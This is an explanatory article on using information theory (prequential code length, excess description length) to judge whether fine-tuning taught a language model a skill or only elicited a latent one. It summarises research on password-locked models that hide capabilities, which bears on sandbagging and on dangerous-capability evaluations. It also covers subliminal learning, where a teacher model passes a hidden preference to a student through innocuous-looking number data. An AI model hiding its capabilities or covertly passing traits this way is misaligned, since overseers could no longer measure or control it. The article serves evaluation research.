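# Judging by bits, rather than examples, whether fine-tuning taught a model a skill

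## Why the number of examples is a poor measure of what was taught

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Developers first pretrain the model on a vast body of general text, and many then fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower set of data or tasks. After fine-tuning, a model often does well at something it did badly before. Fine-tuning may have taught it the skill, or only brought out a skill it already had from pretraining. People often judge which happened by counting the fine-tuning examples. If there were only a few, they reason, the model must have had the skill already.

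Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies demonstrations, which are worked answers for the model to imitate. At each position in a demonstration, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (its numerical parameters) to raise the probability the model gives to the next token. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task without a worked answer to imitate. Each attempt is called an episode, and a checker gives it a reward, often 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure makes the choices in rewarded episodes more likely, and progress shows up as a rising pass rate, the share of episodes that succeed.

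Either form can change all the weights, or it can leave the original model fixed and train a small set of added weights called an adapter, usually a LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, motivates adapters on the grounds that it seems wasteful to use a terabit of weights to store what a model learned from a megabit or a gigabit of training data.

### Eliciting and teaching

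Fine-tuning elicits a skill when the model already had it but did not show it, and teaches a skill when the model lacked it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that ordinary test scores do not distinguish the two. A model with a latent skill and a model without it can start at the same score, and both can improve with more data.

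It is hard to define what it means for a model to have "already had" a skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) offers an informal definition. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across representative inputs, and it possesses the capability if some "reasonable" prompt, one that does not itself provide the capability, would make it do so. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French-English dictionary into the prompt is not. The definition rules out the dictionary because of how much information it contains, but gives no way to measure that amount.

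Whether fine-tuning elicited a skill or taught it matters to anyone who tests models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer systems. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the safety research group Redwood Research, treats testers as stand-ins for outsiders who might fine-tune the model or build software around it. Suppose the testers fine-tune on 200 expert demonstrations and the model then succeeds. If the training elicited the skill, an outsider with access to fine-tuning may get the same result from a handful of demonstrations, or from a clever prompt without any training. If the demonstrations taught the skill, the outsider first has to obtain the experts' knowledge, and someone who has that knowledge needs the model less. Donoway and colleagues describe the information barrier as higher and more predictable when the skill has to be taught.

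### The rule of few examples

LIMA, an influential paper, proposed that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that later training mostly picks the style in which it talks to users. If so, a small set of examples is enough to tune a model. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, rejects the idea that such changes are superficial but keeps much of the inference. Supervised training on mathematics has used as many as 14.3 million instructions, while reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can take a model further, and the essay treats this as support for the view that the behaviors were latent. It also concedes that training after pretraining can teach new skills, and that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new.

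The best experimental support comes from Greenblatt and colleagues, who built models they knew had the skill. They trained each model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it did not. Then they fine-tuned the model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of it. In a talk about the work, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a co-author puts the number at eight examples for MATH, a set of competition problems.

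On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the same kind of recovery took a few hundred examples. The researchers had hidden the skill with the same kind of training in every case, so fine-tuning was always eliciting a skill the model already had, yet the number of examples needed differed by a factor of hundreds. A tester who treated any skill needing more than fifty examples as newly taught would have wrongly concluded that fine-tuning taught the exam knowledge. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that examples containing a whole written response are more informative and harder to memorize. In the talk, the co-author says that each MMLU sample gives the model basically one token of information.

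The password experiments show that a latent skill can come out after few examples, but it does not follow that a skill which comes out after few examples was latent, because examples vary widely in how much information they contain. A trainer can put a thousand demonstrations, or a whole French-English dictionary, into one document and call it one example. An example can also be just a question with the label "yes". A trainer who uses one such label and a trainer who uses one worked solution of 5,000 tokens will both report a training set of size one.

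### Bits and surprisal

To compare such examples one needs a unit that ignores the packaging. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. Three such questions can separate 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 equally likely possibilities, so learning which of the eight is the case brings three bits. The general formula, for an outcome to which the model gave probability p, is

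surprisal = log2(1/p).

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 has just under 10, since ten yes-or-no questions can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. An outcome to which the model gave a probability of 99 percent has about 0.014 bits. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add, and the surprisal of a long answer is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

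The same sum gives very different totals for things that all count as one example:

| One training example | Probability the model gave | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no label, model leaning the right way | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| Yes/no label, model undecided | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Four-option answer, model guessing evenly | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 5,000-token solution, nearly as the model would write it | 0.9 for each token | 760 bits |
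| 5,000-token solution, much less expected | 1/2 for each token | 5,000 bits |
| 5,000 tokens picked at random from 100,000 | 1/100,000 for each token | 83,000 bits |

The last row is an extreme that no sensible text reaches. It uses about 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000. Toby Ord treats this figure as an upper bound on what a token can supply in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The two solutions in the middle have the same length but differ in bits by a factor of more than six, so the number of tokens is a poor measure too. The gap is even wider in reinforcement learning, where a pass/fail reward supplies at most about one bit per episode, however long the episode is.

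Surprisal partly explains the MMLU result. If each answer to a four-option question carries 2 bits, 300 answers carry 600 bits, the same as one 600-token program at 1 bit per token. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how two datasets can contain the same amount of information even when one has several hundred times as many examples.

### Loss as the length of a message

Training already computes surprisals, because the loss that supervised fine-tuning reduces is the average surprisal of the correct tokens. Most software reports this loss in nats, which use natural logarithms, and dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits. A loss of 0.7 nats per token is therefore about 1 bit per token, and a 5,000-token demonstration at that loss carries about 5,000 bits.

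These bits are also the length of a real message. Donoway and colleagues explain this with two people, Alice and Bob, who hold the same starting model and have agreed on every training setting. Alice has the full training set, while Bob has only the questions. Alice wants Bob to end up with the model that her training would produce, but sending the changed weights could take billions of bits. Instead, she sends the answers one at a time, in a code that uses shorter codewords for answers the model considers more likely. Bob decodes each answer with his copy of the model, then both train on it, so their copies stay identical. Suppose the model gives the first answer probability 1/8, then improves with training and gives the second 1/2 and the third 0.9. Alice sends 3 + 1 + 0.15 = 4.15 bits. (A codeword cannot have a fraction of a bit, but a code that packs many answers together comes very close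 to the sum.) This total, with each answer predicted just before the model trains on it, is the prequential code length.

The protocol limits how much the answers can have contributed to the final model's skill. Bob starts with the original model, the questions and the recipe, receives 4.15 bits, and ends up with a model that can do everything Alice's can. The answers therefore contributed at most 4.15 bits, and the rest came from what Bob already had. The count depends on the receiver, and a capable receiver can need very few bits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), models exchanged short interactive messages instead of full responses and reached compression ratios of 0.0006 to 0.004, more than a hundred times smaller than earlier compression with language models.

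### What a skill takes to specify

In the same way, the description length of a rule or skill is the number of bits in the shortest message that conveys it to a given receiver. The idea goes back to Jorma Rissanen, who in 1978 proposed choosing the model of some data that needs the fewest bits in total, counting the bits to state the model and the bits to state the data to a receiver who already has the model.

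If a receiver already reads French, a message that gets it to translate French words only has to specify which of its abilities to use. Picking one of about a thousand equally likely candidates takes 10 bits. If the receiver knows no French, the message has to contain the vocabulary. For 5,000 words, each with an English equivalent drawn from about 8,000 candidates, that takes 13 bits a word, or 65,000 bits in all, before any grammar. A single training document can hold either the 10-bit message that elicits the skill or the 65,000-bit message that teaches it.

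One example can be enough to show a model what the trainer wants. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all acceptable replies to the question of what 2 + 2 is, and a single demonstration shows which kind to give. But they overstate the case when they write that one yes/no label can tell a learner many bits about which of many rules holds, even if the label itself has little uncertainty. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally plausible and 999 of them predict "yes". A "no" rules out all but one and so removes about ten bits of uncertainty, but the learner had given that "no" a probability of 1/1,000, so its surprisal was also about ten bits. A "yes", which is far more likely, would remove almost no uncertainty. Averaged over both answers, a yes/no label never carries more than one bit about the rule.

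Plenty of skills lie between the two French cases. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on medical terms paired with their catalogue identifiers. By the tenth pass through the data, the model had learned all the pairs of which it already had some latent knowledge. It was still learning others through the twentieth. The researchers suspect that for a half-known pair, training only has to raise a probability that is already there. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025), in *From Style to Facts*, go further and call the division between customizing a model for a task and injecting knowledge into it "a distinction without a difference". A count in bits suits this blurred boundary better than a yes/no verdict does, since a half-known fact takes fewer bits than an unknown one.

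A model may not learn all the bits that its training examples supply. Much of the surprisal in a long demonstration concerns wording, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) says that predicting a particular token in the middle of a solution probably matters little to whether the solution succeeds. A thousand labels chosen by coin flip supply a thousand bits but leave the model no better on new questions. Donoway and colleagues therefore take the bits supplied in training and subtract those the trained model would still need for the same number of new examples. They call the difference excess description length.

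Judging a particular case means estimating how many bits it would take to specify the skill to the starting model, how many the training supplied, and how many of those the model absorbed. A training set of 600 bits cannot have supplied the 65,000-bit vocabulary, so a model that translates well after such training got its French from somewhere else. If the training set had 200,000 bits, it could have supplied the vocabulary, and the next step is to check what those bits were about.

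## Choosing which bits to count

A fine-tuning run has several bit counts, which can differ by a factor of hundreds. One is the number of bits the training data supplies to the starting model. Another is how many of those bits the model absorbs in a form that helps it on new cases. A third is the number of bits needed to store the improvement in the changed weights, which may be far fewer than the data supplied.

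The counts can differ greatly. In an invented example, a trainer fine-tunes a model on 50 demonstrations, each a paragraph of free wording that ends in a yes or a no. One of 1,024 equally plausible rules determines the answer. The wording follows no pattern, so it carries 40 bits of surprisal in every demonstration, including the last. At first the model gives yes and no equal probability, and each of the first ten answers eliminates half of the remaining rules. After that, the model has learned the rule and the answers carry no surprisal.

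| Count | Question it answers | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Bits supplied | Could the data have contained the skill? | 50 × 40 + 10 = 2,010 |
| Bits absorbed | How much of the data carries over to new cases? | 2,010 − 2,000 = 10 |
| Bits the weights must hold | How short a message would give the starting model the skill? | log2(1,024) = 10 |

The 2,000 in the middle row is the number of bits the finished model would still need for the wording of 50 new examples. A large supply of bits is weak evidence by itself that the model learned the skill, since nearly all of the bits here went into wording that the model could not reuse.

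### How the counts limit one another

The bits absorbed equal the bits supplied minus the finished model's surprisal on new examples. Surprisal cannot be negative, so the bits absorbed cannot exceed the bits supplied. The bits supplied are also the most that the weights need to hold, because the answers Alice sends Bob are one complete description of the change. That description works only for someone who has the questions and the training recipe, and a receiver without them may need a longer message.

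An adapter's file size can far exceed the amount of information its weights need to hold. A million added weights at 16 bits each take up 16 million bits, even if 10 bits would be enough. Researchers therefore shrink adapters to find the smallest size that keeps most of the gain from fine-tuning. This size is the behavioral rate.

The number of bits a model absorbs can be larger or smaller than the number its weights must hold. If the model in the invented case had kept guessing through 200 verdicts before it learned the rule, the count of absorbed bits would be 200, although 10 bits would still be enough to specify the rule. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the training procedure, because some procedures extract information more efficiently than others, and they advise keeping the procedure the same in comparisons.

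The order can also reverse. If a model is trained on 500 word pairs drawn at random from the vocabulary of 5,000 French words, at 13 bits each, about 476 of the pairs will be distinct, so the weights hold some 6,200 bits. But 500 fresh questions would include about 452 words the model has not learned, which would take 5,900 bits to encode. By this measure it has absorbed only about 300 bits, because most new questions test words it was not trained on.

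A more exact relation holds for a single new question. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, prove that on average

bits saved on a query = bits stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations about answers, such as their format. Examples can produce this gain even if they contain no information about the query, which is why, according to Chlon and Huang, demonstrations with random labels still help. Decoding loss is the shortfall when a model holds information but fails to use it. So apart from prior repair, fine-tuning cannot save more bits on a query than the weights store about it.

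Prior repair can improve a model's predictions a lot while teaching it very little. If the starting model expects every answer in the wrong format, learning one choice of format may save dozens of bits on each query. Learning which of 1,024 rules is right takes 10 bits in the weights but saves one bit on every yes/no question, or 5,000 bits over 5,000 questions. The improvement in a model's predictions is therefore a bad measure of how much the training had to teach.

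### What one label can settle

A label that singles out one rule among a thousand must be very improbable, with a surprisal of about ten bits. Such labels are too rare to provide much information on average. For example, if exactly one of 1,024 equally likely rules gives "yes" for a certain input, a "yes" carries 10 bits.

This happens once in 1,024 times. In all other cases the label is "no", which eliminates a single rule and carries 0.0014 bits. The average is

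(1/1,024) × 10 + (1,023/1,024) × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits.

*ORIE 4742*, a set of lecture slides on information theory, illustrates the same arithmetic with a game. One player hides a submarine in one of 64 squares, and the other shoots at one square per round. The first miss gives the shooter 0.0227 bits. After 32 misses the shooter has gained 1 bit, after 48 misses 2 bits, and a hit on the next shot adds 4 more. The total at the hit is always log₂ 64, or 6 bits, however many misses came first. A learner does better with inputs that split the remaining rules in half. Either answer then gives one bit, so ten such inputs identify the rule among 1,024.

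The one-bit limit on a yes/no label's average follows from the definition of mutual information, the average information that a label Y gives about a rule h:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h),

where H(Y) is the label's entropy, meaning its average surprisal, and H(Y | h) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows the rule. The second term cannot be negative, so I(Y; h) is at most H(Y), and a yes/no label has an entropy of at most one bit. A similar limit applies to each individual label. By Bayes' rule, seeing a label that had probability p multiplies the probability of any rule by at most 1/p. A label with a surprisal of 3 bits can make a rule at most eight times as likely.

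Donoway and colleagues claim more than this in a passage on what they call hypothesis collapse. Their proposition sets two conditions on a learner with m equally likely rules and k possible labels. Exactly one rule agrees with the label shown, and every possible label has the same number of rules behind it, m/k. Both conditions can hold only if m/k = 1, which means there are as many rules as labels. With yes/no labels, there are two rules, and one bit is enough to choose between them. With 1,024 rules, there must be 1,024 labels, each with a surprisal of 10 bits. In both cases, a label gives no more information about the rule than its own surprisal.

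Later they write that the mutual information between label and rule can reach log m bits even when the label's entropy is small, which contradicts the inequality above. In their appendix, they give the label's contribution as log k bits and note that this equals log m only when k = m. The error does not affect their definition of absorbed bits, which they compute from actual losses.

They are right that a particular rare label can carry many bits. Chlon and Huang similarly point out that deleting one piece of evidence from a prompt can be worth many bits, even for a yes/no outcome, if it overturns a confident prediction. In practice, this means adding up the surprisals the model gave the labels. Assigning one bit to each label would overcount the labels the model gave high probability and undercount the few it gave very low probability.

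A teacher who chooses the inputs can convey information through that choice, even when the labels are predictable. Suppose each of the 1,024 rules gives "yes" for a different single input, and the teacher always shows the input that gets "yes" under the right rule. A learner who knows this expects "yes" and gains nothing from the label, but the choice of input identifies the rule, which conveys 10 bits. Bob has the questions before Alice sends anything, so he would already have those 10 bits, and a count of the answers leaves them out.

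Real datasets can have the same gap. An expert who picks 100 questions from a million candidates can convey up to about 1,470 bits through the choice alone, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible choices. A language model probably extracts few of these bits because it never sees the rejected questions, but a cautious count includes them in the supply.

### Ten answers from a stronger model

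All of these counts depend on the receiver. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* describes an experiment in which the receiver gets only ten bits of help. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, attempts a problem and then writes ten yes/no questions about its own solution, such as whether its approach to step 3 is correct. Opus 4.5, the largest model in the same family, answers them, and Haiku revises its work. Only the ten answers have to be sent, because anyone with the same copy of Haiku can regenerate the questions.

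The researchers looked at problems that Haiku had failed and Opus had solved. With the ten answers, Haiku solved 23 to 72 percent of these on easier benchmarks (school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice science) and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones. A full Opus response averaged 164 to 1,083 tokens, depending on the benchmark. At the maximum of about 16.6 bits a token, that is roughly 2,700 to 18,000 bits.

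These results overstate the effect of the ten bits. The 72 percent comes from a set of only 12 problems, and Opus was given the correct solution before it answered. More importantly, in a control where Haiku answered its own ten questions, it still recovered 19 percent on grade-school mathematics (against 23 with Opus), 28 percent on geometry (against 37) and 40 percent on the science questions (the same as with Opus). Opus's answers added no more than about nine points on any benchmark, and most of the gain came from Haiku reconsidering the problem.

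Opus helped more when it also wrote the questions, raising recovery on a programming benchmark from 38 to 52 percent. But Haiku cannot regenerate questions that Opus wrote, so the choice of questions also conveyed information, bringing the total for these runs above ten bits.

Having enough bits did not guarantee success either. Two bits are enough to identify the right option in a four-option question, yet with ten bits Haiku still missed 60 percent of the science questions it had previously failed. Letting it ask a hundred questions instead of ten brought only small and inconsistent gains. The number of bits available limits how well a model can do, and how close it comes to that limit depends on whether it can ask for the information it lacks.

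### Data that teaches only a matching model

Two receivers can also differ in a way nobody could detect by reading the data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a teacher model passes a trait to a student model through data that seems unrelated to the trait.

The simplest demonstration uses a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned from 50,000 labelled images, using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same random weights and trained only to match the teacher's spare outputs on 60,000 images of random noise, without any digits or digit labels. Afterwards it classified 55 percent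 of real test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10 percent for guessing, and individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 percent. The student in the original experiment reached over 50 percent accuracy, according to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026).

This training data contained no digits, but the student learned to read digits from it. The skill came from the teacher, since the student's weights were random before training. The data could carry enough information to teach the skill because the student had to match three outputs on each of 60,000 images. Someone who inspected the data and saw no digits might wrongly conclude that the student could already read them.

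Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that a student reached 75.2 percent accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5 percent, which is chance, when it did not. When the teacher learns digits, its training changes internal layers that feed all the outputs, so the spare outputs shift too. A student that copies this shift moves slightly in the direction the teacher moved if it has the same starting weights, and in an unrelated direction if it has different ones.

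Kitkana and Arora compared each of the student's updates with the update that would most directly have improved its digit reading. The two were only slightly aligned, averaging 0.0075 on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical directions. Removing the shared component from the student's updates reduced accuracy to 10 percent, but the student still matched the spare outputs just as well.

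Language models show the same effect with preferences. Li and colleagues gave a teacher model a hidden preference for cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the results. The student named the cat as its favorite animal 91.1 percent of the time, compared with 3.1 percent for the starting model and 2.9 percent for a student of an unbiased teacher. It takes about 5 bits to specify an answer that the starting model gives 3.1 percent of the time, and a single three-digit number can carry almost 10. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) proposes that the numbers, though meaningless on their own, carry information for a student that shares the teacher's arbitrary internal connections. This explanation also fits the digit experiment.

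Subliminal learning in language models works much better when teacher and student start from the same weights, though this isn't strictly required. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students from families of small models whose starting weights and pretraining data they could vary. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 percent of students had a stronger preference for the teacher's animal than any control, and the median gain among these was 35.3 percentage points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 19 percent beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points, though the strongest gained 61.

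Part of the signal is simply how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only those frequencies. Students that shared the teacher's weights still picked up 40 to 92 percent of the preference in one family of models and 5 to 36 percent in another.

The training settings matter as well as the weights. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaks at a medium adapter size and vanishes when all the weights are trained, though Tang and colleagues did find it when training all the weights of a much smaller model. The test prompt matters too. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, 50.4 percent of a student's answers named the wolf when the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) was the same as in training, and 12.9 percent did when it was empty, against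 a baseline of 8.9 percent. Anyone counting bits for a receiver has to specify the training settings and the test prompt along with the starting weights.

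## Counting the bits in a set of demonstrations

A tester who has fixed the starting model, the training settings and the test prompt can get two of the three counts from one run of supervised fine-tuning. The bits supplied come from the training log, and the bits absorbed come from the same log plus one measurement on the finished model. The method of Donoway and colleagues needs the demonstrations and a held-out set of examples from the same source that the model never trains on.

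1. Fix the starting model, the optimizer, the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights), the batch size and the random seed. Shuffle the examples and keep that order.
2. Just before the model trains on each example, record its loss on that example. Add up the losses of the answer's tokens rather than averaging them, and divide by 0.693 if the software works in nats.
3. Stop recording after the first pass through the data. The sum of the recorded losses is the prequential code length.
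4. Finish the training, with as many further passes as improve the model.
5. Measure the finished model's average loss per example on the held-out set, in the same unit and on the same kinds of token.
6. Multiply that average by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the prequential code length.

If ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the first-pass losses on the n examples and L is the finished model's held-out loss,

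EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

Each example therefore contributes the amount by which its loss exceeded L. On a plot of loss against examples seen, the total is the area between the curve and the level where it settles. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) also uses this picture. Many training programs log the loss with dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network and raises the loss. If the tester then measures L with dropout off, each example's contribution comes out too large, so both measurements should use the same setting.

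### What the subtraction removes

The steps follow from the exchange between Alice and Bob, in which the first-pass losses are the lengths of Alice's messages. Once Bob has the last answer, he has the complete training set and can run later passes without hearing from Alice again, so those passes add no bits and their losses are left out of the sum. Any randomness in training has to match on both sides. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, have the two agree on a random seed beforehand, and note that sending a few settings first adds little to the total.

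Now suppose that Alice has a second set of n answers from the same source. Bob already has the finished model, so she needs n × L bits to send him this set. EDL is the number of bits she needed for the first set minus the number she needs for the second.

### Two sets of eight examples

In an invented example, one training set has short answers, such as a word or a number, and another has long worked answers. After fine-tuning, the model still needs 300 bits to encode a new long answer because there are many ways to write a solution.

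| Example | Short answer: loss | Excess over 1.0 | Worked answer: loss | Excess over 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 900 | 600 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 700 | 400 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 500 | 200 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 400 | 100 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 350 | 50 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 320 | 20 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 310 | 10 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 19.8 | 11.8 | 3,780 | 1,380 |

The short answers have an EDL of 19.8 − 8 × 1.0 = 11.8 bits, and the worked answers have an EDL of 3,780 − 8 × 300 = 1,380 bits. Both trainers would report fine-tuning on eight examples, but the model trained on the worked answers absorbed about 117 times as much information. 11.8 bits can pick one of about 3,600 equally likely alternatives, which might be enough to indicate which existing ability to use. At 13 bits a word, 1,380 bits could hold about a hundred entries of a French vocabulary.

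The prequential code length remains the figure to use when asking whether the answers could have contained a skill. The short answers cannot have supplied more than 19.8 bits, whatever the model did with them. EDL gives no such upper limit, because it can fall well below what the weights stored, as it did with the 500 French word pairs.

EDL also depends on how early the loss fell, which the scores before and after training do not show. If the short-answer model had dropped from 6 bits to 1.0 after its first example and stayed there, its EDL would be 5 bits. If it had stayed at 6 throughout the first pass and reached 1.0 only in later passes, its EDL would be 48 − 8 = 40 bits. When a model improves steadily, its EDL is at least the total fall in loss per example and at most n times that fall. One would expect an early fall when the model already has the skill, and *Bits That Count*, which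 applies EDL to real language models, reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one.

### How the measure developed

The word "prequential" joins "predictive" and "sequential". In *Present Position and Potential Developments*, A. P. Dawid (1984) proposed judging a forecasting method by its one-step-ahead forecasts, each compared with what then happened. A later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, points out that no observation contributes to its own forecast, so the method cannot look good just by fitting data it has already seen. Recording the loss on each example before the model trains on it serves the same purpose.

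Blier and Ollivier applied the idea to deep networks, whose many weights seemed to rule out any short description. Sending a million weights at 32 bits each takes 32 million bits, while the labels of CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, take only 166,000 bits without a network. The prequential code never sends the weights. Blier and Ollivier used it to transmit the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits, with a network that ended at 93.3 percent accuracy on new photographs. For 60,000 handwritten digits, they needed 4,100 bits instead of 199,000, and the network reached 99.5 percent. So if the receiver already has the images, the labels that train a network from random weights to read digits almost perfectly take about 0.07 bits each.

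They also subtracted the finished network's loss on the training data from the prequential code length for the same data, and interpreted the difference as the information that the weights hold about the data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, used this difference as the code length of the model and showed how code length can distinguish tasks that accuracy does not. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the part of speech of about 950,000 words from a language model's internal state. As a control, they gave every distinct word an arbitrary tag, which the probe could learn only by memorization.

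On the language model's lowest layer, the probe scored 96.3 percent on the arbitrary tags and 93.7 percent on the real ones, but transmitting the arbitrary tags took 302,000 bits, against 173,000 for the real ones. One layer up, it scored 91.9 percent on the arbitrary tags and 97.5 percent on the real ones, with code lengths of 515,000 and 96,000 bits. A probe can reach a similar score by reading something already in the model or by learning the task itself, and the number of bits it needs distinguishes the two much better than the score does.

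A code length grows with the dataset, so Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, fixed the quality of the predictor instead of the amount of data. Their surplus description length counts the bits a learner spends, beyond a set level of loss, on the way to a predictor that achieves that level. Donoway and colleagues take the level to be L*, the lowest loss that any model of the same kind could reach:

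SDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L*.

A tester seldom knows L*, and reaching it may take unlimited data. Donoway and colleagues replace it with the loss the finished model reached, which gives EDL. That loss cannot be lower than the best possible loss, so EDL is never larger than SDL, apart from error in measuring the test loss. If the best possible loss on the short answers were 0.8 bits, their SDL would be 19.8 − 6.4 = 13.4 bits, compared with an EDL of 11.8 bits.

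Donoway and colleagues also state that EDL converges to SDL as the data grow, but they prove this only for the gap per example. For n examples, the total gap is n times the distance between the two losses. If that distance shrinks like 1/√n, a rate they give for some models, the total gap grows like √n.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, return to subtracting the training loss and call the result prequential regret, which needs no held-out data. They prove that average regret is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to describe the trained weights to a receiver who knows the inputs and the distribution of weights that the training procedure produces. The proof requires a condition on how well the finished model fits its training labels. The condition can fail if the model underfits or memorizes heavily, and they say it can't be checked directly.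 Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance.

Regret and EDL differ when a model memorizes labels. Suppose a trainer fine-tunes on 1,000 yes/no labels chosen by coin flip, and repeats the data until the model knows all of them. The total loss over the first pass is about 1,000 bits and the final training loss is near zero, so regret is about 1,000 bits. The weights hold those bits, but none of them helps on a new question. Regret exceeds EDL by n times the gap between test loss and training loss, which is a rough count of the bits the model memorized but cannot reuse.

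### When EDL falls below zero

Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL is at least zero on average if the training and test examples come independently from the same source and the training procedure is population-monotonic, meaning that no update, on average, raises the model's loss on that source.

The proof depends on step 2, which records the loss on each example before the model trains on it. At example i, the model has trained only on the i − 1 examples before it, so its expected loss on example i equals its average loss on the whole source. Average EDL is then the sum, over the first pass, of how much higher each intermediate model's average loss was than the finished model's. If no update raises the loss on average, no term in the sum is negative.

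The result holds for small enough learning rates in well-behaved cases, and for training that stops before the model overfits. It can fail if the learning rate is so large that the loss oscillates, or if training continues long past the best point. If training in the short-answer example continues for fifty passes and the held-out loss climbs from 1.0 to 3 bits, EDL becomes 19.8 − 24 = −4.2. EDL falls because the model lost 2 of the 5 bits it had gained on new questions, and the subtraction counts those 2 bits eight times, not because the answers supplied fewer bits.

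To avoid this, the tester can keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on a validation set and measure L on a separate test set. Choosing the version on the test set itself would make L too low and EDL too high. EDL can also be slightly negative by chance, since the theorem concerns the average over many possible datasets. Underfitting can make regret negative too, as Yang and colleagues found in three badly underfitted networks.

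### Which tokens to score

In a short answer, nearly every scored token depends on the skill. A worked answer also contains phrases such as "The answer is", a preferred notation and a house style. Models learn such formatting quickly, and this learning generalizes, so it counts towards EDL. If the starting model expects a different layout, the layout alone might take 10 bits to encode in the first demonstration and 3 in the second. That adds 13 bits, more than the entire EDL of the short-answer set, even though learning the layout adds no skill.

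Donoway and colleagues show with a simplified model that format can cause an early burst of absorbed bits, then a lull before the real skill starts to accumulate. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or teaching the format first through instructions, sample prompts or separate fine-tuning. Any sample prompts become part of the receiver, so the tester has to report them with the count.

Scoring only the final answer undercounts the bits when the model trains on the whole solution. To reproduce the training, Bob needs every token that the training procedure uses. If a demonstration has 300 bits of reasoning and a 2-bit answer, Alice has to send 302 bits. An answer-only score leaves out the 300 bits of reasoning and may even miss the 2 bits, since the reasoning often gives the answer away. That score is suitable for measuring how much better the model answers, but to cap what the demonstrations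 could have taught, the tester has to add up the bits in every token on which the model trained.

### Random labels as a control

A tester can check the procedure by shuffling the answers among the questions and running it again. Shuffling removes the information about which answer fits which question, so EDL should fall close to zero, as Donoway and colleagues report it did in their experiments. If the shuffled run still has a large EDL, the bits came from something other than the skill, or the measurement is faulty.

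Their proof that random labels give an average EDL of exactly zero assumes a model that starts with well-calibrated guesses and keeps them. A real starting model may have a bias to unlearn. Suppose the labels are coin flips and the model initially gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. Half of the labels take 0.15 bits to encode and the other half take 3.32, an average of 1.74. Once the model has learned to give each answer a probability of 1/2, every label takes 1 bit. Each example before that point adds about 0.74 bits to EDL. This is the prior repair that Chlon and Huang describe. The tester can estimate how much it adds by running the control, then subtract that amount from the real run's EDL.

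The control can also come out far below zero. Donoway and colleagues write that memorizing leaves EDL at about zero, but the proof relies on their non-negativity theorem, which doesn't cover training in which memorizing makes the model worse on new questions. Suppose the model has memorized 1,000 coin flips and now assigns 99 percent probability to one of the two answers on every new question. It is right half the time, so encoding a new label takes (0.01 + 6.64)/2 ≈ 3.3 bits on average, and EDL is roughly 1,000 − 3,300 = −2,300 bits. A strongly negative control means that training went on too long.

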